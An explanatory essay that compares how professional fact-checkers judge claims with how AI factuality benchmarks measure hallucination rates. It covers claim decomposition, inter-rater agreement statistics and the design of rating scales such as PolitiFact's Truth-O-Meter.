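# What professional fact-checking reveals about the validity of factuality benchmarks

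## How fact-checkers and factuality benchmarks work

A factuality benchmark tests how often an AI system states falsehoods. Its makers give the system a fixed set of questions or tasks, compare the answers with some record of the truth, and publish a score. The score is often a hallucination rate, where a hallucination is a fluent statement with invented or incorrect content. The rate can be measured per claim or per answer, and the two can differ widely. If a system writes ten answers of twenty claims each, and five of the answers contain one false claim each, then 2.5% of the claims are false and 50% of the answers contain a false claim.

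Professional fact-checkers were judging claims long before language models existed. Both they and benchmark makers use "claim" to mean a statement that someone can judge true or false against evidence, and "verdict" to mean the checker's judgement of it. Editors read the fact-checkers' work, and readers complain about mistakes. If trained professionals are the best available standard for such judgements, their practice may help us assess the numbers that benchmark makers publish.

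### Checking a text before publication

*Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) distinguishes internal from external fact-checking. Internal fact-checkers verify a publication's own text before it is published. External fact-checkers publish an assessment of something already in circulation, such as a politician's speech or a viral post.

Internal checking is the older job. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first dedicated departments in the 1920s. *The New Yorker* did so after an embarrassing error in a 1927 profile of the poet Edna St Vincent Millay, which called her father a stevedore when he was in fact a schoolteacher. The magazine's chief fact-checker recounts the episode in *Trust is a fragile plant* (McIntosh, 2025).

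The process of fact-checking is simple and slow. *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here's how to work with one* (Cross, 2025) describes how it worked at the magazine *SHAPE*, where Cross interned in the days of paper manuscripts. Someone highlighted every verifiable fact and quotation in each article and numbered each one to match an entry on a list of sources. The checker then phoned the people on the list and read them the facts one at a time, separately from the article's sentences ("You live in Los Angeles"), crossing out the words as they confirmed each fact. Writers now do much of the marking themselves, with footnotes and links, but checkers still get direct evidence for small details, such as a photograph of a character in the blue dress that Cross describes.

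At *The New Yorker*, where thirty people worked in the fact-checking department in early 2025, checkers go through the writer's documents and recordings, do their own research on complex topics, and contact almost every person and organisation in the story. Then they decide what the magazine can state as fact, what it must attribute to a source, and what it must cut. When the staff writer Zach Helfand handed in an article about the department, it had seventy-nine errors. In *Vaunted*, Helfand (2025) writes that he spent perhaps a dozen hours on the phone with the checker. Nobody calculated what share of the draft's facts were wrong. An internal checker produces a corrected text, and its readers would have no use for an error rate.

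Checking this thoroughly is expensive, and most of the press has never done it. Daily newspapers have typically relied on copy editors to check facts alongside their other duties, and *Time* and *Newsweek* closed their checking departments in 1996.

### Publishing verdicts on what others have said

External fact-checking developed alongside the web. Snopes started in 1995 by examining online rumours. FactCheck.org followed in 2003, and PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column in 2007. According to a census that Graves and Amazeen cite, 149 nonpartisan operations were active in 53 countries by February 2018. Many subscribe to the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an umbrella body founded in 2015, and their methods have much in common.

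Fact-checkers begin by choosing a claim. PolitiFact's journalists read transcripts, press releases and social media. They cannot check everything, so they ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would hear it and wonder if it is true. Bigot (2020) reproduces these questions in *PolitiFact*, an assessment of the site for the IFCN. FactCheck.org's staff describe a similar search in *Our Process*, last updated in December 2025. They look for statements they suspect are wrong and spend equal time on claims by Republicans and Democrats, reviewing what each side has said in the same venues.

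Next they contact the speaker. Both organisations place the burden of proof on whoever made the claim, so the speaker has the first chance to produce evidence. At FactCheck.org, if the speaker's material shows that the statement is accurate, the writers drop it. Accurate claims therefore rarely reach the published archive. This is a selection effect, meaning that the claims in the archive differ systematically from the ones a reader wants to know about. Under explicit rules in the IFCN's code, a speaker cannot stop a check by staying silent, and a caveat added afterwards does not oblige the checker to abandon the original wording.

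The third step is gathering evidence. A PolitiFact reporter looks at what other fact-checkers have found, searches the web and specialist databases, consults experts and reads relevant publications, preferring original documents to secondhand accounts. FactCheck.org typically uses official sources, such as roll-call votes from the clerks of Congress, employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and budget analyses from the Congressional Budget Office. Under the IFCN's code, signatories check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. Practice varies. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, Glenn Kessler, who ran the *Post*'s column for many years, preferred to do without subject experts and relied instead on his long experience covering Washington.

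The reporter then writes the article, with the evidence on both sides and links to the sources so that readers can repeat the work. At PolitiFact the draft carries a proposed rating on the Truth-O-Meter, the site's six-step scale. (The *Post* awarded Pinocchios, and FactCheck.org uses no scale at all.)

Fact-checkers finish by agreeing on a verdict. At PolitiFact, the reporter and assigning editor settle on a rating and take it to two more editors. The group discusses whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker supplied evidence, and how the site has rated similar statements before. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating, though Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, told the journalism organisation iMEdD in 2026 that the editors usually reach consensus without a vote. This is consistent with what Lucas Graves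 saw when he observed 25 of these meetings some years earlier. According to Ballotpedia's summary, most lasted ten to fifteen minutes and ended unanimously, but a few took hours, and one panel had to replace an indecisive member before it could rule.

FactCheck.org checks claims made by others, but the final stage of its process is more like the internal fact-checking at *The New Yorker*. After a line editor and a copy editor read the story, a fact-checker goes through it word by word before publication.

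### Three kinds of benchmark

Benchmark makers have the same basic task as fact-checkers, but they must check far more text, with far less time per claim. Their tests fall into three broad kinds, depending on what the makers compare an answer with.

The simplest factuality benchmarks consist of short-answer questions. Each question has one or more reference answers, and the model passes if its reply matches one. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA has questions that tempt a model to repeat a popular misconception. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers commonly use such benchmarks to test hallucination detectors, programs meant to spot false answers. A language model answers the questions, and an automatic procedure labels each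 reply as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference. The procedure may count overlapping words or use an AI judge, a language model that gives the verdict. When researchers score a detector, they treat this label as the correct verdict, or gold label.

A short reference answer is little help in grading a biography or a page of medical advice. For long answers like these, researchers use benchmarks that check each claim separately, such as FActScore and SAFE. Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, and died in Paris." Checking this sentence takes four steps.

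1. Extract the claims. This is decomposition, and the aim is a list of atomic claims, each with a single fact and each understandable on its own. Here there are four: Curie was born in Warsaw, Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903, Curie won one in 1911, Curie died in Paris.
2. Find evidence for each claim, in an encyclopedia, for instance, or through a web search.
3. Give each claim a verdict. The first three are true. The fourth is false, since Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps.
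4. Count. One claim in four is false, a claim-level hallucination rate of 25%.

People or models can do any of these steps. Valjakka and colleagues note that, for one set of generated biographies, researchers used GPT-4 to extract the claims and then labelled each one true or false by hand. In a fully automatic benchmark, an AI judge labels the claims too.

The remaining benchmarks are document-based. The model summarises a text or answers questions from it, and the judge checks the output against that text alone. These benchmarks measure faithfulness (whether the text supports a claim), not factual correctness (whether the claim is true). If the text gives a wrong date, a summary that repeats it is faithful and one that corrects it is not. This is the right test for someone who wants a summary of a contract, but a high score does not show that the system knows anything about the world.

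A claim-by-claim benchmark combines elements of both kinds of journalistic fact-checking. It covers every checkable statement in a text, not just the suspicious ones, as *The New Yorker*'s checkers do, and it gives verdicts, as PolitiFact does. The final count comes from neither practice. Benchmarks tend to omit the steps that require people, namely the call to the speaker and the meeting where three editors argue about whether the statement has another reading. The distinction between human and automatic checking is also becoming less clear, since PolitiFact now has an internal AI system for rating claims.

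### Reliability and validity

The usefulness of a factuality score depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its makers say it measures. A score can be reliable without being valid.

A benchmark might include the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?", with the reference answer "Mary Shelley". A model replies, "Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818." An AI judge instructed to mark as hallucinated any answer with content that the reference does not support will mark this one, because the reference has no date. The judge will give the same verdict every time, and so will a second judge with the same instruction. The verdict is perfectly reliable and a valid measure of faithfulness to the reference, but it is wrong as a measure of factual correctness, because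 the novel did come out in 1818. Valjakka and colleagues identify this case, a correct answer with a true addition, as the point where the two criteria give different results, and they argue that automatic labellers often apply faithfulness when the benchmark is supposed to measure correctness.

Fact-checkers can agree on a rating and still be wrong. But if one calls a claim true and another calls it false, at least one of them is mistaken, provided they interpret the claim the same way and mean the same thing by "true" and "false." When such disagreements are common, the ratings are unreliable and cannot be a very good measure of whether claims are true.

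Graves and Amazeen describe a broadly scientific ethic among fact-checkers, by which any reasonable observer should be able to repeat the analysis and see how the checker reached the verdict. PolitiFact's founder, Adair, was more guarded, and granted in *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013) that reasonable people can come to different conclusions about a claim. Fact-checkers also have no answer key against which to test their verdicts. Graves, who worked on a fact-check as a participant observer at a national organisation, argued in *Anatomy of a fact check* (2017) that when the institutions behind the facts are themselves unsettled, checkers rely on how well the available facts cohere, and cannot simply compare the statement with the world.

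The validity of a professional verdict is hard to test directly. Reliability is easier to test, since a researcher only needs two verdicts on the same claim. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) measures how much fact-checking organisations agree, as a media scholar would measure agreement between assistants who code newspaper articles into categories.

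### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the percentage of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict. The trouble is that two people who paid no attention to the evidence would also agree some of the time, and if nearly all claims are true they would agree nearly all of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of claims on which the checkers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but kept their own overall proportion of true and false. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

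Suppose two checkers rate the same 100 claims as follows.

| | B says false | B says true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says false | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| A says true | 5 | 87 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 3 + 87 = 90 claims, so pₒ is 0.90. Each checker calls 8% of the claims false and 92% true. By chance, they would both say "false" on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the claims and both say "true" on 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464, so pₑ is 0.0064 + 0.8464 = 0.8528. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.0472 / 0.1472, or about 0.32.

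Kappa is low here because false claims are rare. If the checkers had agreed that 45 claims were false and 45 were true, with the same ten disagreements split evenly, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Some statisticians consider this sensitivity to rare categories a defect of kappa, and it is a good reason to look at the whole table too. In this table, though, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which claims are false, and those are the claims a hallucination rate counts. Of the 13 claims that at least one checker called false, both checkers called only 3 false.

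Yet both checkers would report the same rate, 8%. Two benchmarks could likewise have identical hallucination rates but differ on most of the claims they count as hallucinations.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, corrects for chance in the same way but is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. It also handles more than two raters, missing verdicts, and ordered scales on which "half true" is closer to "mostly true" than to "false".

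## What counts as one claim

The calculation of kappa above started with two checkers rating the same 100 claims. With ordinary prose, someone first has to decide what the claims are. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and 1911." It has one error, since the 1911 prize was in Chemistry. The share of true claims depends on how a checker divides the sentence:

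| Division | Claims | True | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Her birth; her prizes | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; Physics prize in 1903; Physics prize in 1911 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| The same four, plus: won a Nobel Prize in 1903; won a Nobel Prize in 1911 | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The facts and verdicts in this table are undisputed, yet the claim-level hallucination rate falls from 100% to 17% as the sentence is split into more claims. The last row counts some information twice, but the sentence does state that Curie won a Nobel Prize in each of those years, and she did. Overlap can also lower the share of true claims. Adding a seventh claim, that Curie won the Physics prize twice, would reduce it from 83% to 71%, because that claim is false.

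### Words and statements

Magazine fact-checkers never have to choose between these divisions. At *The New Yorker*, and in the documentation department of the German newsmagazine *Der Spiegel*, checkers mark off a text word by word as they confirm it. In the sentence about Curie, a checker would tick "Warsaw", "1867" and "1903", stop at "1911", and send the sentence back with "in Chemistry" added. The smallest unit is the safest for this job because any word might be wrong. Checkers don't count the ticks, so it doesn't matter if neighbouring words overlap in what they state.

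Political fact-checkers use a larger unit. They give a single verdict on one statement from a speech or a post, so they have to decide what it would convey to its audience. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) uses PolitiFact's published checks to find out what such a verdict depends on. In one example, a Facebook post from January 2021 said that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. An annotator broke PolitiFact's reasoning into three questions, asking whether Pelosi bought the stock that day, whether the order requires all federal vehicles to be electric, and whether the purchases were improper insider trading. The annotator could not answer the first two from PolitiFact's summary, and answered "no" to the third.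 The post never mentions insider trading, but PolitiFact objected that the post falsely implied it.

To collect such questions on a larger scale, Chen and colleagues gathered 6,859 PolitiFact claims, discarded those with three verbs or fewer, and hired eight freelancers with experience in literature or politics. For each claim, the freelancers read the paragraph in which PolitiFact justifies its rating and wrote the yes-or-no questions it answers. Two freelancers annotated each of 1,200 claims, producing 6,555 questions in total. The researchers then sorted the questions for 100 claims by hand. On average, a claim had about two literal questions, which a reader could ask from its wording alone, and one implied question, which required further knowledge. Most implied questions required knowledge of the subject (39%) or of the claim's background (38%). Others concerned what the speaker was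 hinting at (17%) or whether a statistic supported the point it was used to make (7%), such as whether the country with the most gun deaths also has the highest rate.

The freelancers reconstructed the fact-checkers' work from the published fact-checks, and the sample leaves out simple claims that depend on one number. Within those limits, the way claims were divided into questions was fairly consistent between annotators. When the researchers compared two annotators' questions on 50 claims, 18% of the questions had no counterpart in the other annotator's set.

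Two further experiments show how this kind of division differs from a list of atomic claims. In the first, the researchers trained a language model to write the questions. It recovered 74% of the literal questions and 18% of the implied ones from the claim alone, and 95% and 50% when it could also read PolitiFact's justification. The model was small even for 2022, and current ones would surely do better. Still, the gain from the justification suggests that some questions only occur to a checker who has begun to look at the evidence. An automatic method usually fixes its list of claims before the search starts.

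In the second experiment, the researchers tried to reproduce PolitiFact's verdict by mapping the share of questions answered "yes" onto the six steps of the Truth-O-Meter. For 50 claims, the result was off by about one step on average, and by 0.73 of a step after one of the researchers removed irrelevant questions. One reason for the error was that some questions were more important than others. PolitiFact's editors can give the decisive part of a statement more weight, or treat the statement as a whole. The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler have objected to this freedom in dividing statements. A benchmark that averages over claims gives every part the same weight.

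### How automated methods split a text

Most automated methods derive from FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023). *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it extracts claims. A program splits a passage into sentences, then a language model breaks each sentence into independent facts, guided by an instruction and a few worked examples. The score is the share of the resulting claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

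Wei and colleagues published SAFE in 2024 and compared its verdicts with those of human raters. SAFE keeps the splitting, then uses a model to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, discard claims that are irrelevant to the question, and search Google for evidence on the rest. Because a model can score well on the simple ratio by saying very little, SAFE's users also choose a target number of supported facts, *K*, and an answer with fewer than *K* loses marks.

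Neither method has a good way to handle sentences that are not factual claims. An answer about Warsaw might advise visiting in spring, which no search result will show to be true or false. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims. It also combines splitting and rewriting in one step, and keeps details of time and place attached to the claim they modify.

Ambiguous sentences are also hard to split into claims. "The laboratory employed chemists and physicists from Poland" may or may not mean that the chemists were Polish. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson introduced in 2025, has a separate stage for such cases. A model first selects the sentences with verifiable content, then checks whether each has more than one possible reading. If the context doesn't settle which reading is right, the model extracts no claims from the sentence. Otherwise, it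 splits the sentence into claims. This avoids verdicts on claims the writer never made, but the ambiguous sentence is then not counted in the score.

VeriScore's longer claims bring back the difficulty in the first row of the table. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so if only the year is wrong, the whole claim counts as false. RefChecker, which writes every claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, splits the sentence into three claims, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million. Without the year and the exclusion, a judge cannot tell which population figure to check that claim against.

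TriQua is designed to check each fact as a whole but score its parts separately. A model extracts a base triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches qualifiers to it, here the year and the exclusion. The AI judge receives the fact with all its qualifiers and, if the evidence does not support it, marks the component that is wrong. A fact with *m* qualifiers counts as *m* + 1 units, and the program counts repeated units once. The sentence about Curie could become five units: her birth in Warsaw, the year 1867, the Physics prize, the year 1903 and the year 1911. If the judge marked 1911 as the error, the score would be 80%, which none of the divisions in the table produced.

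Fact-extraction systems can find very different numbers of claims in the same text. Liu and colleagues ran three of them on the same 200 GPT-4 answers, on subjects including business, psychology and virology. RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore 10,686. TriQua extracted 15,216 units, or 10,032 facts after removing duplicates.

People have not agreed on what counts as one claim either. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) ask whether "The dog was brown and very tall" contains two facts or three, and point out that the field has no agreed definition of an atomic fact. They wrote detailed guidelines for extracting facts from German administrative documents and revised them several times, but annotators still differed in how finely they split conditions and lists joined by "and". Only three documents had two human annotators, so the size of the disagreement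 is uncertain.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

Splitting a sentence often produces claims that can't be checked on their own. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's publication of special relativity in 1905 and his 1921 Nobel Prize. A simple split produces a second claim that begins with "He". Replacing "He" with "Albert Einstein" makes the claim checkable. Most recent methods include some form of this rewriting, which is called decontextualization.

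Replacing a pronoun is harmless if the model correctly identifies what it refers to. But suppose a biography describes both of Curie's Nobel Prizes and then adds, "She shared it with Henri Becquerel," which is true of the 1903 prize. If the model writes "Marie Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize with Henri Becquerel," it has turned a true statement into a false one, and the error will lower the biography's score.

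The rewriter may also add too much. If the claim becomes "Marie Curie, the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize with Henri Becquerel", it is no longer atomic, and the judge might reject it because of the detail about the Sorbonne. The opposite error, removing a falsehood, is harder to notice. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty that a model could make true while splitting it, which would make the answer's score misleadingly high. Similarly, a model that has read about Curie might replace a false statement about her Chemistry prize with the true claim that she won it in 1911.

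Making a claim self-contained can make it less faithful to the text. Liu and colleagues used two AI judges to assess both properties on the 200 GPT-4 answers. VeriScore's claims stood alone more often than TriQua's (97–98% against 94–95%), but the original text supported them slightly less often (96–97% against 98–99%). These differences are small, and AI judgments are noisy. The researchers also read some of VeriScore's claims themselves and found that it sometimes added context with no basis in the source.

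### The case for fine splitting

Good extractors rarely distort the text they split. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had a language model extract the claims from 15 long answers, and two of the researchers compared all 410 with the original text. One claim was unfaithful to its source, 13 made no sense without their context, and three were missing from the list. *VetScore* (2026), a study of long answers to veterinary questions, reports a somewhat higher error rate, with problems in 11 of 120 segments. These included five slight changes of meaning but no invented or omitted claims. After the researchers corrected the splits by hand and ran the check again, scores changed by an average of 0.07 for the affected segments and 0.006 across all 120.

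In these checks, researchers tested their own systems on small samples to see whether the extracted claims match the text. They did not test whether another equally faithful extractor would divide the text the same way. Still, the checks make it unlikely that distorted claims account for most of the falsehoods in a published rate, at least for a recent extractor and fairly plain prose.

Small claims are also easier to judge. Bouchard and colleagues had two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o, grade the same material against Wikipedia. Agreement between the two (kappa) was 0.78 to 0.84 on single claims, depending on which model had written the answers, and 0.63 to 0.70 on whole sentences. A likely reason is that a sentence is more often partly right than a single claim is, and each judge then has to decide how to grade it.

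The main practical advantage of a fine split is that it shows where an error is. An editor who learns that the 1911 claim is false can correct it without having to search the whole Curie sentence for the mistake. Software can also act on individual claims. In the same study, the researchers estimated their confidence in each claim by checking whether the model repeated it when it answered the same question several times. When they discarded the less certain half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

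### Effects on the score

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the choice of splitting method matters when the text stays the same. They took the FActScore biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, and ran seven methods of decomposition on them. The models date from 2023 or earlier and made far more errors than current ones, but the comparison is between methods of splitting. Here are the averages for four of the seven:

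| Method | Claims per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsest prompt (WiCE) | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Finest prompt (the researchers' own) | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser (PredPatt) | 33.2 | 24.1% |

The parser was defective. It turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim that rights are civil, and another of its claims was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." Without the parser, the averages range only from 33.0% to 35.3%, even though the finest method produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. Those two methods have the same average, but from the coarsest to the finest, GPT-4's score fell from 54.8% to 51.1%, while that of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, rose from 33.7% to 35.0%. GPT-4 ranked third under the parser and first under each of the other six methods.

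Splitting sentences into claims produced some of the apparent falsehoods. When the researchers removed every claim that the original sentence did not support, the average score under their own method rose from 33.0% to 35.6%. They recommend this filter, which takes few resources, for general use. They also propose judging a method by how many claims it extracts that the original sentence supports. Huang objects that a splitter could score well by repeatedly paraphrasing one claim, as happens in the last row of the Curie table.

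Grading sentences instead of claims changes the score more than changing the prompt does. Bouchard and colleagues graded Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies both ways and found that 72.3% of the claims and 46.2% of the sentences were correct. (The first figure excludes subjective claims, so the two do not cover exactly the same material.) A simple formula can't convert one rate into the other. Sentences had about five claims on average, and if errors fell at random, only about 20% (0.723⁵) of five-claim sentences would be free of them. The actual share is much higher, probably because errors cluster and sentences vary in length. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored higher than Gemini-2.5-Flash by claim (73.3%) but lower by sentence (45.5%), although the differences are too small to matter much.

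Comparison with human scores does not settle which unit is best, because the human scores also depend on a choice of unit. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies with scores from human annotators. The average difference was about 8 percentage points when they counted each qualifier as a separate unit, and between 9 and 10 when they counted whole facts. But the human scores were shares of atomic claims, and scores based on whole sentences might have favoured counting whole facts.

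### Effects on the accuracy of verdicts

Splitting a statement changes the count of claims, and it can also change whether the judge gets the verdict right. In the usual experiment, researchers take statements with known verdicts and have the judge assess each one either whole or in parts. When the judge assesses the parts, it accepts the statement only if every part passes.

Splitting a text into claims can prevent a judge from overlooking a false detail. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a program that checked news summaries whole caught only 52% of those with hallucinations, though 83% of the summaries it flagged did contain them. Checking claim by claim often caught 95% or more, but with more false alarms. The second method also divided the source documents differently, so splitting may not account for all of the improvement. In *Distill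 and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the judge similarly tended to accept an unsplit claim when the evidence supported only some of its parts.

The rule for combining verdicts causes the false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent. It will pass a true four-part statement only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Each further split lowers that rate by adding another verdict that could be wrong.

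Hu, Long and Wang (2025) found a trade-off of this kind in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, which examined why earlier studies had reached conflicting results. Simpler claims are easier to judge, but splitting introduces noise, which grows with the number of claims. The paper reports that weaker judges gain the most from simpler claims, whereas extreme splitting breaks up simple facts and makes them redundant or ambiguous. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise treats the right level of splitting as something to tune for each judge, and argues that a fixed policy works badly on texts whose density of facts varies.

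Splitting mostly does not help strong judges, at least on short statements. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's performance when it judged atomic claims, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues made a newer comparison using statements that came with their evidence. One of their judges, a large Qwen model from 2026, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 86.2 on whole statements. When the statements were split, it scored 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With TriQua, the judge lost points mainly by rejecting statements that the annotators had marked as supported. The researchers read 50 of the errors made with a smaller judge and blamed both excessive strictness and flawed or ambiguous labels.

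Results on numerical claims show that splitting doesn't always help. In *QuanTemp* (2024), it improved F1 by 31.6% on statements that compare quantities. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) split numerical claims into yes-or-no questions like those of Chen and colleagues, and performance fell. Some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the main one. The model also already generated several lines of reasoning for each claim, so the questions added little.

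Splitting can still help a strong judge search for evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by about 6 percentage points on one dataset when each part had its own evidence. When all parts had the same evidence, F1 barely changed on that dataset and fell by nearly 7 points on another. This matters for benchmarks of long answers, where the judge has to find the evidence. A search for the whole Curie sentence might return a general biography, while a search for the 1911 prize would probably return the Nobel Foundation's page on the Chemistry award. The tests that supply evidence for short statements do not measure this advantage.

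### Choosing a unit

The right unit depends on what someone will do with the verdict. It should be the smallest thing that could be wrong if the goal is to correct a text. If the goal is to tell the public whether a politician misled them, it has to be the statement as listeners would understand it, because parts that are each true can mislead when combined. Someone who will act on every line of a medical answer needs to know whether the entire answer is free of errors, which they can't learn from a claim-level error rate of 2%.

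When comparing models, the exact size of the claims matters less than using the same extractor for every model and removing duplicates and claims the text never made. Even then, the comparison may favour one writing style over another, since an extractor may extract more claims from a plain list of dates than from a long qualified sentence. Publishing the number of claims and the share of answers without any error alongside the rate would let readers see some of this effect.

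A claim of any size needs enough context for a judge to determine what would make it true. The benchmark doesn't have to count the same unit that the judge reads. TriQua's judge reads a fact together with its date and place and then marks the wrong part, much as a magazine checker reads the whole sentence about Curie before circling "1911".

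## What a verdict means

PolitiFact has six verdicts, most automated benchmarks have two or three, and FactCheck.org has none. Verdicts also differ in what they describe. "False" describes the claim, "not enough evidence" describes the result of a search, and a high number of Pinocchios can partly describe the speaker.

### Rating scales

PolitiFact's definitions are the same in the principles that Adair published in 2013 and in a later version, PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*:

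| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with "nothing significant missing" |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but "needs clarification or additional information" |
| Half True | Partially accurate, but "leaves out important details or takes things out of context" |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression" |
| False | "Not accurate" |
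| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and "makes a ridiculous claim" |

*The Washington Post*'s column awarded one to four Pinocchios, and occasionally a Geppetto Checkmark for a claim that was unexpectedly true. The Washington Post's *About The Fact Checker* defined them as follows:

| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| Geppetto Checkmark | "The truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth" |
| One Pinocchio | Some omissions and exaggerations, but "no outright falsehoods" |
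| Two Pinocchios | "Significant omissions and/or exaggerations", with or without a factual error |
| Three Pinocchios | "Significant factual error and/or obvious contradictions", or a technically correct statement taken badly out of context |
| Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |

Both scales combine truth, completeness and outrageousness. Suppose three mayors talk about burglary. The first says correctly that burglaries fell by 10% last year but doesn't mention that they rose by 50% the year before, so the statement is true but incomplete. The second says they fell by 12%, which is false but gives roughly the right impression. The third says the city has abolished burglary, which is false and ridiculous. An editor with a single scale has to decide whether the first mayor or the second deserves the worse rating. Taken literally, PolitiFact's definitions give the second mayor the worse rating,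 though many voters would feel more misled by the first.

On PolitiFact's scale, True and Mostly True both apply to accurate statements and differ only in completeness. At the other end, Pants on Fire adds ridicule to False, but Markowitz and colleagues point out that ridicule does not make a statement any more false. The *Post* could give two or even three Pinocchios to a statement with no factual error.

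The *Post* also took the speaker's conduct into account. It judged prepared texts more harshly than remarks in live interviews and made allowances for politicians who admitted an error. According to Ballotpedia, repeating a debunked statistic could raise its rating over time. In 2018 the column added a Bottomless Pinocchio for claims rated three or four Pinocchios that a politician had repeated at least 20 times. In a passage reproduced in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, Kessler wrote that after that many repetitions there could be no question that the politician knew the facts were wrong.

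Because a verdict depends on so many factors, two organisations can agree on the facts and still give very different ratings. The *Post* gave four Pinocchios to President Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land.

Snopes, which also checks rumours and photographs, has labels for problems that a scale from true to false doesn't capture. AllSides, a company that rates media bias, lists "miscaptioned", "outdated" and "unproven" among them in its review of the site. A miscaptioned photograph may itself be genuine. Snopes also defines what it is rating more narrowly than PolitiFact does. Each article prints a claim at the top, and according to Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings*, the rating applies to the exact wording of that claim. PolitiFact's editors consider the wording too,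 but also the question that prompted the statement and the point the speaker was trying to make.

Researchers who use verdicts from many organisations have to translate them into a common set. Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?*, entered 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 into Google's search engine for fact-checks and read the definitions used by every organisation in the results. They reduced the verdicts to four categories: false, partly false, true and unratable. Three coders categorised the verdicts that were written as sentences, and their high agreement (alpha of 0.82) suggests the translation is fairly reliable. But it loses information. "Partly false" covers any mixture of truth and falsehood, so readers of the translated data can't tell whether a claim contained an error or left something out.

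### The argument over ratings

FactCheck.org has always declined to use a rating scale. Its co-founder Brooks Jackson, quoted by Ballotpedia, argued in 2012 that some statements are clearly true and some provably false, but that there is no agreed way to measure degrees of falsehood in between. His example was a senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll that PolitiFact cited, 40% called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the statement Mostly True and later changed the rating to Half True. FactCheck.org would have called it false and added that the senator could correctly have said that conservatives were the largest of the three groups. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also uses no scale and summarises its findings in a sentence or two.

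Adair, who devised the Truth-O-Meter, now accepts part of this criticism. In *PolitiFact at 15* (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2022), he agrees that reducing a complex fact-check to a rating such as Half True is subjective, but considers such ratings a great service to people who don't want to read a 1,000-word article. A 2017 article on the debate by Poynter, the journalism institute that runs the IFCN, adds that ratings give search engines structured data. They can also provoke angry reactions, it says, which force reporters to build the strongest possible case. Its objections are that readers may read only the rating and that editors' standards may gradually shift. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, compared ratings to a critic's stars, which draw readers into the review.

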